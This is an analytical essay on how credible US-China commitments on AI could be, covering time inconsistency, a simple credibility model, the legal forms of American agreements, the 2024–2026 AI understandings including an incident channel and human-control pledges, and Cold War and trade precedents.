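# Executive deals and codified rules as a basis for credible international AI commitments

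## What makes a promise between states credible

International agreements on dangerous technology depend on governments keeping their promises, and there is no court or police force above them to make them do so. Rivals have made such agreements anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic nuclear weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines one of the more ambitious proposals, Plan A of the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause their most advanced AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers during the pause.

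Suppose an American president promises that no company in the United States will train AI systems above a certain level of capability, provided China observes the same limit. Beijing needs a reason to believe this, because if China holds back its own laboratories and the American promise then fails, China may never recover the lost ground. Washington has the same worry about any promise from Beijing.

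A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect a state to keep even when breaking it becomes attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. The paper adds that game theorists use a stricter definition, in which adversaries must believe this because keeping the promise will be rational for the state when the time comes. The difference matters because adversaries can believe a promise that the state will not keep.

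Leaders can make such promises in two broad ways. A discretionary deal is a bargain that a leader makes case by case and can change or drop without anyone else's consent. A codified rule is a written obligation that applies generally and needs a legislature, a court, another state or a fixed procedure to undo. The best-known argument for preferring rules comes from economics.

### Time inconsistency

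A promise that is best to make today may not be best to keep later, a problem called time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not put up dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere and the government would have nothing to protect. But they expect that once the houses stand, the government will prefer paying for levees to letting the houses flood. So they build, and the government puts up the levees. It ends up with houses it did not want and the bill for protecting them, even though each of its decisions was sensible when it was made.

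This problem can arise even when the government is neither foolish nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assumed that everybody agreed on the goal and that policymakers knew what their actions would do. But by the time the government decides about levees, householders have already chosen where to build, and officials have no incentive to consider how expectations of their decision affected that choice. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem, but the announcement cannot. A foreign investor faces the same difficulty after sinking money into a mine, because power shifts to the host government once the assets cannot move, as Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2020) explain in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*

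Two governments may want a mutual pause in AI development when they sign it, because it gives their researchers time to make the technology safer. But if both comply for a year, cheating becomes more valuable, because a secret training program would then win a lead that was out of reach while both sides were racing. Each government can foresee this before signing, so each has a reason to refuse the pause or to keep a hidden program.

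In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Without monitoring, advancing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does (3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, 1.0 instead of 0.6 if it advances). Both countries therefore race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the mutual pause. The flood plain was an easier case because the government and its citizens at least wanted the same thing.

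Kydland and Prescott concluded in favor of rules, but a written rule helps only if something makes it hard to abandon. In one of their models, on tax credits for investment, the government would later want to abandon the best rule. Rules can also become outdated when the technology changes quickly. A limit on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, may cover the wrong systems two years after it takes effect, and a leader free to act alone could correct it much faster than a legislature.

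### Precision and consent

Arguments about deals and rules often confuse how precisely a promise is worded with whose consent a government needs to undo it. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, observed that agreements vary in their legal form, in how much they demand and in whether they include any review mechanism. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, make a similar point about non-binding agreements, which international law does not govern and whose breach has no legal consequences. These agreements can be vague or precise, with or without enforcement mechanisms.

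Actual agreements fall on every side of these distinctions. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set detailed numerical limits, but the American government regarded it as non-binding, and a president could withdraw from it unilaterally. The Senate approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's article on disarmament obliges the nuclear powers only to pursue negotiations in good faith. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had both Senate approval and a precise limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement is a single broad principle that either leader could drop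 unilaterally.

Precise wording mostly helps a rival recognize a breach. If a text caps training runs at a stated amount of compute, a larger run breaks it, whereas states can dispute what a promise of "responsible" development means. A consent requirement slows down a leader who wants to leave openly but does much less to stop one who cheats in secret.

### From summit statement to statute

In the United States the form of a promise largely settles who has to agree to it. The main forms, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) describes in detail, are these:

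| Form | Who makes it | Legal force | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statement | President or senior officials | None | President alone |
| Signed non-binding understanding | President or an agency | None | President or the agency alone |
| Sole executive agreement | President, on constitutional powers | Binding in international law | President alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, with a majority of both houses of Congress | Binding in international law | Presidents claim they can, unless the statute restricts them; some scholars disagree |
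| Article II treaty | President, with two-thirds of the Senate | Binding in international law | In modern practice the president, subject to the treaty's exit terms |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Binding at home | Congress, by another statute |
| Agency regulation | An agency, under powers from Congress | Binding at home | The agency, usually by a fixed procedure that courts can review; Congress |

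More formal commitments are not always more credible. An Article II treaty is the hardest commitment to make, yet presidents now regularly end treaties without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether they may. A statute needs smaller majorities than a treaty, and no president can repeal one. But a statute alone creates no obligation to other countries, so Congress could repeal a domestic ban on some kind of AI training without breaking a promise to China.

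Governments can combine a treaty with a domestic law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by treaty and passed a separate law in 1998 to implement it, so a president who left the convention would not repeal the law by doing so. China's formal procedure for ratifying important treaties adds a weaker check, because the Communist Party's leadership controls the legislative body that ratifies them.

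Most American promises take forms lighter than a treaty. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements are executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Bradley and colleagues separately collected over three thousand non-binding agreements. Arms control is a partial exception, because a 1961 law generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a "military significant manner" except by treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether a cap on training a general-purpose AI system would count as a limit on armaments, and a president could avoid the question by choosing a non-binding understanding.

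The parties to an agreement may disagree about whether it is binding. Iran insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal was binding, while the United States held that it was not. A non-binding promise can still have value because it can draw on reciprocity and reputation. Bradley and colleagues point out that international law itself relies heavily on both.

### A test for credibility

Whether those pressures are enough depends on what a state gains by breaking its promise and what it stands to lose. A simple inequality sets the two against each other. A promise holds if

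p × (R + C) ≥ T

T is the gain from breaking the promise, and p is the chance that the other side detects the breach. R is the future value the state loses if the deal collapses. C is the legal and political penalty for breaking the promise, such as lawsuits, sanctions or a damaged reputation.

R comes from adding up what the deal is worth in every later period. If V is the gain per period and δ (delta) is the weight that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one, then

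R = δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV/(1−δ)

A δ of 0.9 means a benefit next year counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. The weight is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that the deal will outlast the leaders who made it.

The inequality comes from comparing keeping a promise with secretly breaking it. A state that keeps its promise receives V now and R later. A state that secretly breaks it receives V + T now. With probability 1−p nobody notices and it still receives R later; with probability p it loses R and incurs C. Keeping the promise is at least as good when V + R ≥ V + T + (1−p)R − pC, which simplifies to p(R + C) ≥ T.

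As a base case, let V = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.5, C = 0 and T = 3. These values are illustrative and don't describe any actual government. Then R = 0.9/0.1 = 9, and p × (R + C) = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. This exceeds T, so the promise holds even though breaking it carries no legal or political penalty. With the other values fixed, the promise holds until T passes 4.5 or the chance of detection drops below one in three.

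A theorem in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) shows that if two parties deal with each other indefinitely and mutual defection is a credible threat, keeping the contract is always an equilibrium above some level of patience. In the base case, that level is δ = 6/7, or about 0.86.

A state may also withdraw openly. The other side then learns of it at once, so p is 1 and the comparison becomes 9 against 3. T would probably shrink as well, since a rival with warning can restart its own program before the withdrawing state gains much.

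The test also assumes that one detected breach ends the deal. Governments often respond more mildly, with a complaint or a partial suspension, and a state that expects a mild response has less to lose than R. The test makes an error in the other direction by treating a breach as a single event with one chance of detection, when a secret program that runs for years gives inspectors many chances to find it. Both sides have to pass the test, and even then, in Gan's version of the problem, a race is still possible, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too.

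Legal form mainly affects C, the cost of breaking a promise. Hathaway notes in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that negotiators may choose a binding text even when direct legal enforcement is unlikely, because breaking it may bring reputational costs and reciprocal penalties, and domestic courts may enforce it. If those costs came to 2 in the base case, the left side would rise from 4.5 to 5.5. Their actual size is uncertain. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

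### Why AI makes the test harder to pass

AI can make T very large. Patell and Guest discuss the extreme possibility, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They consider it far from clear that AI could confer one. But a state that expected to gain one would find ordinary penalties trivial, and a rival that feared this would discount any promise backed only by such penalties.

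An advantage of that kind would also reduce R. States hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured side can retaliate later. A state with overwhelming power would have little reason to fear retaliation. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, because new people take office and the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach.

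Detection is difficult because a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and train stronger models. Without inspection or technical monitoring, a forbidden training run could proceed inside an openly acknowledged data center. Good monitoring would make such a run easier to detect, which raises p in the test. It would also lower T. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of defecting.

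Cheating also has to be discovered early enough for the discovery to be useful. In Gan's model, a country's payoff is 2.5 if it keeps the pause, 3.2 if it alone cheats, and 1.0 if its cheating is discovered in time. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is therefore enough to deter it. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But the stock of chips keeps growing while the models stand still, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years of compliance, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months, and monitoring that gave a 32 percent chance of timely discovery at the start would give only about a 17 percent chance.

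Governments could pay for more monitoring until it costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's main example, which uses illustrative values, that happens after 18.9 months, while Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Deterrence is harder between countries with similar resources. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

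## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

The AI agreements that the United States and China have reached since 2024 are all non-binding. Officials announced them in summit readouts, fact sheets and television interviews, and either leader could end any of them alone. Most commit the two governments only to talk. Two, from Lima in 2024 and Shenzhen in 2026, are about keeping humans in charge of military decisions.

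### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation came mainly from the White House and the State Department, and the Chinese delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry. The two sides issued no joint statement. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

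Biden and Xi reached a more definite understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Defense Department statement of nuclear strategy, and American officials had been urging China to match it. The promise therefore required no change in US policy, and there is little sign that China wanted to give up human control. Because both sides have so little to gain from breaking such a promise, they can keep it even if nobody is likely to detect a breach.

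Detection would be very unlikely, because both states keep their nuclear command systems secret and the Lima statement did not define control. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but it is hard to say how much control he has if he cannot check the warning.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said at the time that the two sides were discussing "guardrails" for AI, according to Daily Pioneer's *Trump Xi Summit 2026 Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China* (2026). The summit set up no AI body, but the White House wrote in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. The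 Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the phrase was Xi's.

The phrase matters for AI because Beijing has since tied the AI talks to it. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks integral to this relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He said the relationship rested on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", though the White House's wording does not include "respect".

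Tying AI to other issues makes a government's AI commitments more credible, because breaking them puts more at risk. But it also makes them more fragile, because a quarrel about something else can end the AI talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. The military talks did not resume for more than a year.

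### Washington, September 2026

The first AI session under Trump took place during the eighth round of US-China economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks thus moved from the diplomats who had met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs, led on the American side by Bessent.

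Xi's state visit followed within days, and each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces both. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and there would be a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council wrote that the two sides had agreed on establishing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", that the next exchange would take place "in November 2026", and that the channel was for "AI incidents".

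Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference could matter because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A government that wanted to stay quiet about an accident with an ordinary chatbot could argue that the channel was not meant for it.

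Such an accident may already have happened. According to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on a CNN report (虎嗅网, *中美AI具体谈了什么*, 2026), an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The commentary infers from the dates that CNN's story, published two days before the negotiators met, led to the incident channel. Neither government has made that connection, and plans for the dialogue, at least, were first reported in July, before CNN's story (Asia Times, 2026).

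The channel is barely more than an intention. In September Bessent described an emergency line and named runaway AI agents as one of the main risks, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had announced who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

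Commentators have compared the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline had an annex on circuits, routes and equipment. A 1971 agreement then required the two governments to report any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. But nobody has published an equivalent for AI. According to the Huxiu commentary, the open question is who decides that an incident is serious, and Beijing does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

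Even a well-specified communication line works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs and Beijing declined. The September summit addressed this problem separately. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the ministry gave few details.

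### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on November 19, and the three public accounts of what they agreed about AI do not match. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on a financial news site. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

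The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but he did not mention weapons. Xinhua used "AI" when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's.

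Bessent's account is the most specific, but in the CNBC interview that AsiaOne reported, he described the agreement in three ways that differ widely in scope. He first said humans would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone that selects its own target or a missile defense system that fires too fast for a person to react. The last covers only the start of a large operation, which no government is known to want to leave to a machine.

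The narrowest version also fails to cover the danger that the cargo ship exposed. Humans ordered that boarding operation and were about to carry it out because an AI system had given them false information, so it would have complied with Bessent's rule. An analyst with the time and authority to check the system's work prevented it, and a useful pledge would have to promise analysts that time and authority. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

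It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions it, although Xinhua does mention a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. As of December 5, a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and was expected to cover tariff cuts and the trade truce.

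### What would count as a breach

The table sets out what each understanding asks of the two governments and who has publicly confirmed it.

| Understanding | Promise | Confirmed by | What would break it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None beyond meeting | Both governments | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Handing the launch decision to a machine | Espionage or a leak |
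| Beijing, May 2026 | None; the two sides discussed "guardrails" | Bessent | Nothing | Not applicable |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views, with the next session due in November | Both governments | Missing the date | Neither side reports a session |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Never opening it; arguably, hiding a serious incident | The incident becomes known some other way |
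| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | To have some | Trump | Nothing, until someone defines them | Not applicable |
| Human involvement, November 2026 | A human takes part in major military action | Bessent; Xi spoke only of human control in general | Launching a major operation with no human involved | Espionage or a leak |

The dialogue is the only item with a date, so it is the only one whose breach an outsider could notice unaided. It is also among the least important, since a missed meeting harms nobody directly. The military promises matter far more but are almost impossible to check from outside.

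The incident channel has a different weakness. A government that reports an accident reveals something about its systems and their flaws to its rival, and the rival can't easily tell whether a silent government is hiding an accident or has had none. Each side would have to value the other's warnings enough to keep sending its own. That is plausible for an accident that could start a war, such as the cargo ship, because a war would harm both governments, but much less plausible for an accident inside a secret research program.

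### The debate over what comes next

Some observers see these as modest but useful first steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the Washington summit that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders. Fudan University (2026) similarly judged in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. A Chinese press commentary, 千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), went further and presented the dialogue as a standing platform through which the two countries could improve safety evaluation and assess risks jointly.

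The Cold War offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and that fear may explain both agreements. The record on AI is less encouraging. The talks that began in Geneva lapsed, and two years later the two governments started again with different officials and a new name for the subject. The idea of human control did survive the change of president, and Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, though the evidence for it is weaker than for the Lima text.

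Others favor continued talks with very few commitments, and Trump is closest to this position. After agreeing to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, likewise concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that competition was unchanged after the Beijing summit and that engagement would be a way to manage tensions and test commitments. On this view, a binding limit would constrain the country that is ahead, and talks are enough to prevent accidents.

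The weak point of that position is the assumption that accidents can be separated from the race. Bessent said the human-involvement pledge had "nothing to do with competition". But the side that lets machines decide faster may gain an advantage in a war, so the time inconsistency problem applies here too, and the pressure to remove humans from decisions would be greatest when the pledge mattered most.

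The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that scientists and former politicians launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon, published a draft international agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks chips. Both proposals identify things a government might want to do and would have to give up, which almost nothing agreed since 2024 does. The main objections are that inspectors might not catch violations and that neither government has shown any interest in signing.

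China's official position does not fit neatly into any of these camps. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, Guo said Beijing wanted to continue the exchanges but regarded the United Nations as the main channel. Each country backed the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, but those resolutions are not binding either.

Each government also has reasons to doubt the other's motives. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In early September, while the two sides were preparing the AI dialogue, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's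 model. Beijing responded to the accusation but still held the talks.

Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators suspected Washington had asked for the talks because it was losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten restrictions whatever the talks produced. Later events give them some support. The Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named those limits among the main threats to the détente.

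## How a negotiated deal holds without legal force

The promises that Trump and Xi have made on AI give neither government a legal claim if the other breaks them. Governments keep many such promises anyway. They may want to keep dealing with each other, they may exchange concessions in stages too small to be worth cheating on, they may have tied the deal to other things they value, and their leaders may want their future promises to be believed.

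### What holds a deal together

Future dealings are usually the main reason a state keeps a deal that has no legal force. In the test for credibility, their value is R, which a state loses if the deal collapses. R deters cheating only if the other side is willing to end the cooperation, even though it would lose something too. Governments have shown this willingness in trade. When Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, Beijing announced tariffs of 84 percent from April 10 and 125 percent from April 12, according to a World Economic Forum timeline. Since then, neither government has had much reason to doubt that the other would retaliate within days. Tariffs are also public, so a breach cannot stay hidden the way a secret training run might.

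Splitting an exchange into small stages lowers T, the gain from breaking the promise. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, argued in 1960 that parties who cannot trust each other with one large exchange may manage a series of small ones, because neither risks much at any step. In the base example, where p × R is 4.5, the promise would not hold if cheating gained 6. If the parties can split the deal into two steps, and cheating at either gains only 3, the promise holds at both, provided the future value of the deal stays the same.

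Staging a deal has two limits. If both sides know which step is last, no later step deters cheating on it, and the expectation of cheating there can undermine the earlier steps. Some concessions are also hard to divide. Governments can scrap warheads or cut tariffs a few at a time, but once two countries have paused AI development, the one that secretly resumes gains the whole lead. They could still approach a pause in stages by exchanging lists of data centers, then admitting inspectors to a few of them, and only then limiting training.

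When a deal is linked to other issues, breaking it also puts benefits in those areas at risk. Beijing has tied the AI talks to its wider relationship with Washington, and in September 2026 the two governments announced the AI dialogue together with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce (Reuters, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026).

### The case for deals

George H. W. Bush signed START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. Two months later he announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons on television, and Moscow responded within eight days. AI companies release new models every few months, so rules that took nine years to negotiate would cover systems no longer in use.

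Deals can also be secret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would take its Jupiter missiles out of Turkey within months. An open trade would have angered Turkey and looked weak at home. The missiles were gone by the end of April 1963, although Moscow had no document to prove the promise. Secrecy suited that promise because the United States had to carry it out only once. A secret pledge to limit AI training would have to last for years, and few people outside the two governments could notice a breach or object to it.

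A deal also avoids the Senate, where 34 members can block a treaty. Defenders of deals can fairly say that the alternative to a weak deal is often no agreement at all. In 1999 the treaty banning all nuclear tests won only 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Even so, the United States went more than thirty years without an explosive nuclear test, under a policy that any president could have changed.

Finally, leaders can update a deal at their next meeting, for example when a compute limit no longer fits the technology. But a leader can also loosen a limit just because it has become inconvenient. The other side cannot easily tell these two kinds of change apart unless the deal specifies in advance what evidence justifies a change.

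### Whose reputation is at stake

A leader who breaks a promise may find it harder to get others to believe the next one. *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) models this effect. Leaders in the model tell the truth in a crisis because they want other governments to believe them in later ones, and a leader caught lying loses that credibility.

In one version of the model, reputation belongs to the country, so a leader's lie also damages whoever governs next. In the other, it belongs to the leader, and citizens can restore the country's credibility by replacing him. This gives a leader who answers to voters an additional reason to be honest, because he could lose his job for lying. The argument depends on voters caring about their country's credibility, and it concerns statements made in crises, when another crisis may soon follow.

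Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested experimentally whether people attach reputations to leaders or to countries in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). In August 2014, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge then, how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Each person then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

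People who read that A had stood firm in the past put the chance that it would do so again at 80 percent, compared with 35 percent among those who read that it had backed down. In the versions where the leader had complete control of foreign policy, the record changed estimates by 51 points if the same leader had made it and by 28 points if a predecessor had. Part of the reputation therefore survived a change of leader. The part tied to the leader was about 24 points when he controlled policy and 16 points when he had very little influence.

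A second experiment in early 2015 used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran and found the same pattern with smaller effects. The leader's part of the reputation was 11 points when he had a lot of influence and 5 when he had little.

These experiments measured resolve, meaning willingness to stand firm in a dispute, rather than a record of keeping agreements. The participants were members of the American public, and officials who follow another government closely may reason differently. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to pay more attention to who holds power, which would make the effect stronger. If the finding carries over to promises, discretionary deals would lose much of their credibility when the leader who made them leaves office, because these are the promises over which a leader has the most control.

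Trump's record would do little to make his commitments credible. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 he raised one set of tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent less than a week after imposing it, and to 125 percent the next day. He also put tariffs on Canada and Mexico, with which he had signed a trade agreement in 2018, although he soon exempted goods that met the agreement's terms. Governments still kept making deals with him, which suggests they relied mainly on their ability to retaliate.

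### How political change weakens a promise

The base example assumed that the deal would continue as long as both sides complied. Suppose instead that politics gives it only a 0.75 chance of surviving each period, because a new leader may drop it or the present one may lose interest. A benefit next period is then worth less, since it may never arrive:

δ = 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

R = 0.675/(1 − 0.675) ≈ 2.08

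p × R = 0.5 × 2.08 ≈ 1.04

The gain from cheating is still 3, so the promise fails. Both governments have less to lose by cheating, even China's, whose leader faces no election. Xi may expect to remain in office, but an American decision to leave would end the deal for China too.

Better monitoring alone cannot make this deal hold. Even if the other side detected every breach, p × R would be 2.08, still below 3. With the original detection rate of one half, the deal would need at least a 95 percent chance of surviving each period.

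That is hard to achieve in American politics. Suppose each period is a year, a new president arrives every four years, and each new president has a 50 percent chance of dropping the deal. If that risk is spread evenly over the term, the deal has about an 84 percent chance of surviving each year, and p × R is 1.56. The promise would hold only if detection were nearly certain, which would raise p × R to 3.11. Spreading the risk evenly also understates it in the last year before an inauguration, when it is greatest.

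Staging the exchange would help more. If the governments could split it into three steps, each with a gain of 1 from cheating, 1.04 would be just enough, again assuming the steps did not reduce the deal's future value.

### Unwritten nuclear cuts in 1991

On September 27, 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts on October 5, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Neither side signed an agreement or accepted inspections. These parallel statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

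The United States could easily keep its half of the deal because it had little to gain by breaking its word. Many of the weapons had lost their purpose when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and Washington worried more about warheads going missing as the Soviet Union broke up. In July 1992 Bush announced that the United States had brought home the weapons he had promised to withdraw.

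Nobody outside Russia knows how fully it complied. Estimates of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads in 1991 run from about 12,000 to more than 21,000, and American officials have since put Russia's at no more than about 2,000. Russia certainly made deep cuts, but it might have retired many of the warheads without any promise, because warheads age and it was short of money in the 1990s. In 2004 Russia reported that it had almost finished, except for some ground-force warheads. Later that year an American assistant secretary of state said Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. Russia replied that the cuts had been gestures of goodwill and had never created obligations.

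There was no forum for settling the dispute. Washington could not prove a breach without inspections, and because the deal had no text, the two governments did not even agree that there was anything to breach. Neither side restored its old arsenal in response, perhaps because neither wanted the weapons back at the time. That has begun to change, as Congress has funded development of a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, a type of weapon Bush took off American vessels.

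The initiatives are good evidence that rivals can move fast without a treaty when both want much the same thing. That evidence applies poorly to a limit on advanced AI, because each government would believe it was giving up something valuable.

### Phase One and the missing purchases

The United States and China signed the Phase One trade deal in January 2020, and China committed to more than the United States did. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, while the United States held back some planned tariffs. The text was detailed, but Congress never voted on it and no outside tribunal could rule on a complaint.

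China committed to buy at least $227.9 billion of US goods and services in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021, or $502.4 billion in all, according to figures from Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, as given by the livestock industry site Cattle Range (2022). Bown wrote in an assessment reposted in WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* that actual exports of the covered goods and services came to $288.8 billion, 57 percent of the target. Without the additional $200 billion, the target would have been $302.4 billion, so China bought less than if it had kept its purchases at their 2017 level.

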